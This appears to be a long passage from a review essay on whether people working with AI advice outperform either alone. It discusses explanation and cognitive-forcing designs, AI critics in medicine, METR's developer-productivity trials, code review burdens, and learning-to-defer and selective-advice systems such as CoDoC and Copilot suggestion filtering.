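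In the four failures taken together, clinicians deferred to the AI too little rather than too much. They kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answers in 66% of the cases where only the AI was right. The clinicians judging inflammatory lesions adopted the AI's right answers as often as those judging colitis, and gave up fewer of their own right answers. Yet with the AI they did worse than the better of clinician or AI alone, while the colitis group did better. The two AIs were about equally accurate, and only the AI was right in about 12% of decisions in each study. But only the clinician was right in 15% of the decisions on colitis, against 9% of those on inflammatory lesions, so the colitis group had more chances to correct the AI. The result therefore depends on how accurate the people are and where the AI's errors fall, as well as on how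 the team settles its disagreements. The counts fit this explanation better than a dominance trap, which may well exist where people see the advice at once, but for which these studies are weak evidence.

### Explaining the advice

People who can see why an AI gave its answer should be able to spot faulty reasoning and reject the answer. Many early experiments seemed to confirm this, but they used AIs far more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could raise scores just by persuading people to defer to the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

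The teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's.

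Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting its advice did not tell them the right answer, and the team's accuracy did not rise.

These findings agree with the lack of an average effect in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Explanations that make an answer easy to check are an exception. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A quoted sentence from a contract might make checking that easy, while a list of influential words usually would not. Explanations of medical images may not either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised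 study in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Making people think before they accept it

Another repair, which researchers call cognitive forcing, slows people down by making them answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Someone who has already thought about the problem should be better at noticing bad advice.

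Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. When the AI was wrong, these requirements cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so those given wrong advice still did much worse.

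Over all questions, people scored 57% with forcing and 56% without it, well below the AI's 75%. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that their score on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, so the forcing designs replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

The same trade-off appeared with advice from GPT-4o. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), nearly 400 people answered logic questions before and after seeing advice that the experimenters had arranged to be wrong half the time. Their accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Copying the AI would have given 50%, so they did worse than the AI alone even though they had answered first. With ordinary advice, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 66% of its right answers and rejected 44% of its wrong ones. Highlighting the words the AI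 was unsure of lowered the first figure to 52% and raised the second to 62%. Leaving people to work out the final answer themselves changed the figures to 58% and 63%.

A plain reminder to verify the information did best, with 71% and 56%. But it did not significantly raise accuracy, and in a second task, estimating the number of objects, people did not clearly get better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that people see every day may also lose its effect.

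More recent tests are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. Those who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their feedback was less accurate than that of the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions,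 but these results give designers little reason to adopt them.

### Training people on the AI's errors

If people knew where an AI tends to fail, they could overrule it there and trust it elsewhere. Campagner and colleagues propose training people with examples of the AI's errors and practice disagreements, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judging reviews learned after every answer whether they had been right. Their teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. On the book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes, explanations did not increase the harm from wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to be wary after seeing obvious errors. But everyone judging reviews got the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the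 feedback from that of the advice.

In the hotel and bird experiments, notes on the AI's weak spots helped, but people saw them while making each decision and did not have to learn anything. Radiologists did not improve steadily as they practiced with CheXpert. Training is still a plausible repair, but there is little evidence for it.

### Using the AI as a critic

An AI critic lets the person do the work and then points out problems. The person then considers a specific objection, which may be easier than judging a complete rival answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. In a randomised trial, 70 doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group could use the AI from the start. Doctors in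 the other group first answered using ordinary resources, such as medical databases, and then gave the AI their answers.

Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it, and 85% when they had it from the start. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either team's score. Both ways of working therefore helped doctors, but neither achieved complementarity. Answering first brought no advantage, and on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about 9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. When doctors revised their answers to these parts after seeing the AI's comments, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

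An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, although that AI alone did about as well. This comparison is some of the best evidence that design matters, but it is not conclusive because the doctors in the later trial had more experience with AI. Only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The trial also showed a weakness of AI critics that see the person's answer. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. But in a sample of cases where it received the doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it went first, the figure was only 3%, measured against the diagnoses of doctors working alone. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.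 A system could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

AI critics have also done well in real clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics, where a language model reviewed clinicians' decisions and marked serious concerns in red. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also seem to have learned from the criticism, as the share of their visits that initially drew a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The study does not show whether clinicians with the tool did better than the AI would have done alone. It also did not show a clear benefit to patients. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that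 could be due to chance.

### Changing the partner or changing the screen

None of these trials shows that changing how or when people see advice can take a team from performing worse than its better partner to outperforming both. Critic designs have the best record of improving on people alone. Forcing designs can reduce over-reliance, but much of the gain disappears when people also reject good advice. That tradeoff is still worthwhile where following a wrong answer does far more harm than ignoring a right one, as with a dangerous drug.

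The teams that did better than either the person or the AI alone mostly had members of similar accuracy who made different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues created such differences deliberately, by giving people extra information or training the AI on what people find hard, and both changes improved the team's performance. There is therefore a stronger case for choosing and training an AI to complement its users than for redesigning the screen that shows its answers.

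## The view that the losses fade as tools improve, and the evidence from coding

Choosing and training an AI to complement its users takes effort, and some people doubt it will be necessary. They think the losses come from weak tools and inexperienced users. Many of the experiments used simple classifiers or older language models, and participants often had little practice with them. If they are right, better models and more practice should remove the losses without any special design.

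The pooled experiments don't settle whether the losses fade as tools improve, because their averages mix very different tasks. Coding allows a better test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has studied software developers' speed several times since early 2025, while the tools were improving.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI features.

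The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, which are software projects whose code anyone can read. They knew these projects well, having contributed to them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it were free to choose any tool, or none. They recorded the time they spent, including the time for changes that a reviewer asked for. The effect of AI is

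S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

A negative S means that AI saves time. The estimate was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), so the developers were slower with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

The trial measured time, not accuracy. Developers were slower with AI than without it, but their code was of similar quality in both conditions. The AI working alone was no better than the developers. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

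To see where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its output and checking it. The screen was idle for longer too. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

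Unreliable suggestions can take more time than they save. Suppose a piece of code takes 20 minutes to write by hand, and the AI's version is usable 44% of the time. Using the AI then saves an average of 0.44 × 20 = 8.8 minutes of writing, so the developer loses time if asking, waiting and checking take longer than that. If the AI's version is usable 90% of the time, the limit rises to 18 minutes. This assumes that usable code needs no repair, which was often untrue in the trial. More reliable tools should therefore help a great deal, and Becker and colleagues expected that they could speed up even these developers.

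The setting contributed too. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well, and they reported that the AI did worse in big, complicated projects and didn't use knowledge nobody had written down. People starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code might have gained time with the same tools. The evidence on causes is only suggestive, because the researchers examined 21 possible explanations with too few tasks to test each one separately.

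Inexperience explains the slowdown less well. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. That is a short time to learn a new way of working, but these results give little support to the second half of this view.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had saved 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes and later believed they had needed 48, but they actually needed 71. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

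The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. One possible reason is that working with AI can feel easier without being faster, as some of them reported.

People who don't notice a loss have no reason to change how they work, and surveys of their opinions won't reveal it. This makes the large gains people now report hard to interpret. In a METR survey from May 2026, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a growing feeling that the newest models speed developers up by at least 50%, but treats the 2025 trial as still the best evidence available.

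The survey had separate questions about speed and value because people also change what they work on when they have AI. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a small tool in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, a tenfold speed-up. If the tool is worth only two hours of work, nobody would have built it without AI, and the gain in value is closer to twofold. The developer could accurately report the tenfold figure, but an employer would be wrong to expect ten times as much useful work.

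### Measurements with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimates for the change in task time were:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
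| Late 2025 | 10 returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change for the returning developers is what the better-tools view predicts, but all the intervals are wide. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, and the one for the returning developers slightly overlaps the interval from the first trial.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

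These refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is. If AI saves a developer 10% of her time on half of her tasks and 60% on the other half, and she submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. The developers who stayed away also probably expected the most from AI. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made people less willing to accept the inconvenience. For these reasons, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how large.

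A reanalysis also supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had predicted a substantial benefit from AI. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they withheld probably had above-average gains. The trial also had problems whose effect is harder to predict. Developers who used AI agents, programs that work through a task by themselves, often did something else while the agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long the original task took.

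A fixed task avoids some of these problems because participants can't withhold it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, participants had to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or Fable 5 from June, so nobody had to work without AI. It counted only the hours each person actively worked, up to eight. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

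That is a large difference for models released four months apart. But both teams used AI, so the difference shows how much more useful one tool was than the other, not whether either team did better than a person or the AI alone. The task also suits AI unusually well, since its success is a single number that a computer can measure.

Everyday coding shows much less of a difference. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption as a natural experiment, comparing 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of proposed code changes that entered a project within a week was 1.4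 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3) and 0.9 points lower after five other model upgrades (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The number of accepted changes per week did not clearly rise either.

This measure could easily miss a real benefit. Well over 90% of the changes were already being accepted into the projects, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers had accepted 95% themselves, so acceptance mostly means that the author considered the work finished. It doesn't show how long the work took or how good it was. Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older models could already do. That would explain why a better model made little difference here but a large one in METR's pilot, where there was always room to work faster.

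The companies that build the models might benefit first, because they have the newest tools and a lot of practice. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

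Together, these results make it likely that AI now saves many developers time, including some whom it slowed down in early 2025, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The trials also don't show what happens to people who are still learning to code.

### Code quality and review

Code written faster can be worse. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early warning of this. Its 47 participants, most of them students, worked on five programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or keeping users away from restricted files, in which a mistake could create a security hole. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, while the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

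On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure, and METR later found the same misplaced confidence about speed. Participants who gave the assistant more specific instructions got more secure code from it, so skill in using the tool mattered here.

Other studies from the period found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing in C made only about 10% more security errors with AI than without it. Their assistant was a weaker version of Codex than the one in Perry's experiment, so a better tool can't be the reason for the milder result. The choice of language may explain it, since Perry and colleagues also found mixed effects on their only C task. A 2023 replication of an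 earlier test did find some progress in the tools, with the share of insecure suggestions falling from about 37% to 27%. All of these figures come from older models.

Quality problems can also take up time that the developer doesn't see, because someone else has to check the code. Chen and Stratton studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted any.

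After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. Older assistants, which suggest code as a person types, had much smaller effects. But the number of tasks firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% from agents. The researchers found no sign that the tasks had become longer or more complex.

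Much of the missing gain seems to have gone into code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Some of the checking that slowed developers in METR's first trial has moved to reviewers. A developer may truthfully report working faster even though the firm completes little more than before.

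Records from the analytics company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The records don't show what would have happened if AI use had not spread, so they are weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's comparison between firms.

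Output did not fall, so this is not a loss compared with the person working alone. But the evidence shows that a better coding tool doesn't by itself produce a proportionate gain when people still have to check everything it writes. Better models could ease this bottleneck if their code needed less correction, or worsen it if they just produced more code. The data end before the release of Fable 5 and later models, so they can't show which is happening now.

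### Better tools and the AI alone

Most of the comparisons so far have been with the person alone, and they fit the better-tools view fairly well. Comparisons with the AI alone fit it less well. Anthropic had two teams of people program a robot, one with its model Claude and one without. On the four tasks both teams completed, the team without AI needed 361 minutes and the team with AI needed 181. Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself, finished the same tasks in under 10 minutes, about 19 times faster than the team with AI. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 later than the teams, so part of this gap may reflect a newer model.

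The four-cell table shows how a better AI can turn the team's loss against the person alone into a gain while leaving the team further behind the AI. In the earlier example, people dropped 90% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and took up 30% of the right answers only the AI had. The person scored 70%, the AI 80% and the team 67%. If the AI instead scores 95%, with Ω shrinking from 10% to 2% of cases and R growing from 20% to 27%, the same behaviour gives the team 76.3%. The team is then about 6 points above the person alone, rather than 3 below, but almost 19 points below the AI, rather than 13.

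Even if this person caught all of the better AI's mistakes, they would have to accept about 93% of its answers in cases where it is right and they are wrong to match its performance. Practice might teach people to defer that often. But the closer they come to accepting every answer, the less they add, and the simpler it becomes to let the AI decide alone.

This argument assumes that the AI can do the whole job, which is often untrue of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for its employees. In coding, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. An AI that looks better than its human partner on a test may therefore still need that person's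 help to produce usable work.

Such cases leave room for people and AI to do better together than either would alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a hypothetical curve, drawn by METR, that shows this result. The result depends on people choosing well when and how to use the AI. The developers in the 2025 trial had that choice, and screen recordings show that they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they could, although it slowed them down on average.

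## The view that the assistant should hold back when its help would hurt

People who don't notice that help is hurting their performance, like the developers in METR's first trial, are unlikely to refuse it. Some researchers therefore want the assistant to hold back. If a system can identify in advance the cases where advice lowers accuracy, showing the advice anyway does avoidable harm.

Cases where advice hurts can be common. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. People made an estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of predictions the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, or roughly one prediction in nine overall, seeing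 the algorithm's estimate made the person less accurate. On average, people still did better with the advice than with none. Noti and Chen argue that people usually have to monitor the algorithm for mistakes, which they do poorly, and that software could take over part of that job.

### Ways of holding back

An assistant can hold back in several ways:

- It can show nothing and leave the person to decide alone.
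- It can wait until the person has answered. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used this order at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient before a language model commented on it.
- It can ask a question or point to evidence without giving an answer. For example, it might draw a doctor's attention to an abnormal blood result but not name a diagnosis.
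- It can give its answer and state its doubts, as when GPT-4o's advice appeared with the uncertain words highlighted.
- It can pass the whole case to one party, which is deferral.

When the assistant stays silent on a case, people avoid any bad advice but also miss any good advice. Milder forms of holding back leave more of the advice available, so people can still follow it when it is wrong. The cognitive forcing designs described earlier also delayed advice, but on every case. Holding back is meant to be selective, so its success depends on choosing the right cases.

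### When advice is worth showing

For a case x, the assistant should show its advice only if

P(person right | x, advice shown) − P(person right | x, no advice) > c,

where c is the cost of showing the advice, such as the time it takes to read, expressed in the same units as accuracy. The left-hand side is the gain rR minus the loss hΩ from the four-cell table, applied to one kind of case at a time.

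Whether the assistant should hold back depends not only on its confidence but also on the person's unaided accuracy and how they respond to advice. Suppose an AI reports 75% confidence on three groups of cases and is right on 75% of each. Suppose also that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and that having to read the advice is as bad as losing one percentage point of accuracy.

| Person alone | Right answers given up when the AI is wrong (h) | AI's right answers taken up (r) | Change in accuracy | Decision |
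|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 50% | −5.25 points | Withhold |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | +13.75 points | Show |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | +1.5 points | Show |

In the top row, only the person is right in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The person follows the AI's wrong advice in 40% of the first group, losing 0.4 × 22.5 = 9 points of accuracy, and its right advice in 50% of the second, gaining 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 points. The person in the middle row is much less accurate alone, so there are more mistakes for the AI to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The person in the bottom row is as accurate alone as the one in the top row but better at resisting wrong advice, so the same AI helps them overall.

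People vary a great deal in how they respond to advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's answer differed from an AI's prediction. People who were least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while the most confident switched 36% of the time. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that asking people how sure they are would help a system predict whether they will follow its advice.

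### Learning to defer

The older research is mostly about deferral, which avoids part of the problem. If the person never sees the AI's answer, the system only has to predict whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, not how the person would respond to the answer.

Even this needs more than the AI's confidence. Earlier "rejection learning" systems passed a case on when they were unsure, and treated every pass as equally costly. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor makes matters worse if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed cost of passing with the loss from the person's actual decision:

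total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss],

where s is 1 if the system passes the case and 0 if the model decides. Training works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the correct answer and a person's decision.
2. For each case, have the model produce a prediction and a probability of passing.
3. Calculate the expected loss, weighting the two parties' losses by that probability.
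4. Adjust the model to reduce the total, and repeat.

If the model's loss on a case is 0.5, the person's is 0.2 and the probability of passing the case to the person is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. Raising the probability to 90% cuts it to 0.23, so training pushes the system towards passing similar cases. After training, the system passes a case when the probability exceeds 50%.

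Madras and colleagues tested their system without human participants. They used records of criminal defendants and health insurance patients, and trained other models to stand in for the human decision-makers. In one test, the stand-in had extra information but made random errors on one group, such as younger defendants, and was less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to pass the stand-in fewer cases from that group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone.

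Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simplified the training by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts pictures into ten categories gets an eleventh output, and the training loss for each picture is

L = −log p(correct category) − [person right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the person classified the picture correctly and 0 otherwise. When the person was wrong, training rewards only the correct category. When the person was right, it rewards deferring as well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss produces the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. For example, if those probabilities are 90% and 75%, the ideal outputs are 0.90/1.90 = 47% for deferring and 0.75/1.90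 = 39% for the best category, so the system defers.

Training both parts together also lets a model with limited capacity neglect cases the person handles well and concentrate on the rest. Joint training had the largest advantage over comparing two separately trained confidence scores when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert, joint training scored 70% and separate training scored 62%.

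The test that came closest to involving real people used labels that online workers had already given to a standard set of small pictures. A simulated average worker, whose answers were drawn from those labels, got 95.2% right. The combined system got 96.3% right, about one percentage point more. The model classified about half of the pictures and got 99.2% of those right.

### Deferral in medical imaging

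Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic AI they buy. CoDoC, a system from Google and its research partners, works around this by adding a small deferral model that needs only the AI's confidence score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

CoDoC's deferral model learns from past cases for which the hospital has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't distort them. The hospital decides how much catching disease matters relative to avoiding false alarms. For a new case, CoDoC uses only the AI's score. It defers at the scores where clinicians have the advantage, and they read those images without the AI.

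The largest breast cancer test used recorded scans from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements:

| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the usual readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The improvement over the usual readers in clearing healthy women was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers caught was not. The larger benefit was a drop in workload from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7.

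In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC correctly cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without the disease than three of five commercial AIs did, without a significant loss in detection. It did not improve on the two strongest AIs. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, it gained almost nothing over those two. CoDoC could not use their scores to identify enough cases where radiologists would do better.

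All of this was simulation on past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later study of liver scarring that took the same approach, reports that a similar division of scans cut the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best deferral rule is computationally infeasible in general, so working systems have to use approximations.

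### Advice at selected moments

Noti and Chen tested selective advice on people who made every final decision themselves. In their system, the person first estimates a defendant's risk. A second model then uses the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to determine whether to show the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, each labelled by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person.

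That label leaves out how the person responds, but this is a reasonable simplification here. A defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, so the truth is 0% or 100%, and people improve their estimate by moving it any distance towards a more accurate one. Their response then affects how much the help changes their accuracy more than whether it helps or hurts. With yes-or-no answers, people can't move partway, so they gain nothing unless they switch.

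In the live test, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 real past cases. The linear score is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the truth. The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance, which gives relatively more weight to large errors.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always, after making their own | 0.578 | 0.770 |
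| At random times | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the trained model chose to show it | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80. Selective advice beat constant advice on both measures, but the team beat the algorithm only on the linear score. No real system could match the bottom row, because it required knowing what each defendant went on to do, but it shows how much better-timed advice could improve the results. The trained model chose correctly 74% of the time.

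The better scores came with a trade-off. If estimates above 30% count as "high risk", people with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% with constant advice. A court that cares most about preventing violations might prefer constant advice.

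People also followed advice more when it was rarer. They adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time with selective advice and 31% with constant advice. Better timing may explain some of this, but among people who saw advice at random times, those who saw less of it also followed it more. This complicates the decision rule, because estimates of how people respond to constant advice may be wrong once the system starts to hold back.

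Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, directly estimate the benefit of showing advice. Nobody can judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so they give each case to different people, only some of whom see the advice. They train one model to predict people's errors with advice and another to predict them without it, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated benefit. If a system may advise on only 20% of cases, the best policy is to advise on the 20% with the largest benefit, leaving out any where the benefit is negative.

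Poor estimates can make this policy worse than never advising, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the harm. If the estimates have a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points and the system advises on a quarter of cases, the error rate can rise by at most √0.25 × 10 = 5 points. The estimates are for an average person, so they may be wrong for someone unusually skilled or easily swayed.

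On benchmark data, the method beat both always showing advice and never showing it. In two live user studies, the fair comparison was with people who chose when to see the advice, and the learned policy did better or about equally well, depending on the task. People seem to have followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it, which may have reduced the policy's advantage.

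### Hiding code suggestions

Programming assistants raise the same question about time. GitHub Copilot, as it worked in 2022, suggested code whenever a programmer paused. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, calculate how likely a programmer must be to accept a suggestion before it is worth showing:

minimum probability = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion).

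If a programmer waits 1 second for a suggestion and takes 5 seconds to check it, each suggestion takes up 6 seconds. If writing the code by hand takes 40 seconds and editing an accepted suggestion takes 10, accepting it saves 30. A suggestion with less than a 6/30, or 20%, chance of being accepted therefore wastes time on average.

The researchers could not predict checking times well, so their filter relies on the probability of acceptance. One model uses the code and the programmer's recent actions, and can rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. If that model's prediction is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model determines whether to show it.

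Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on two weeks of recorded use by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A stricter version could have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. By these figures, the stricter version would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot and found that such filters raise the acceptance rate, but the recorded data can't show whether programmers work faster with them.

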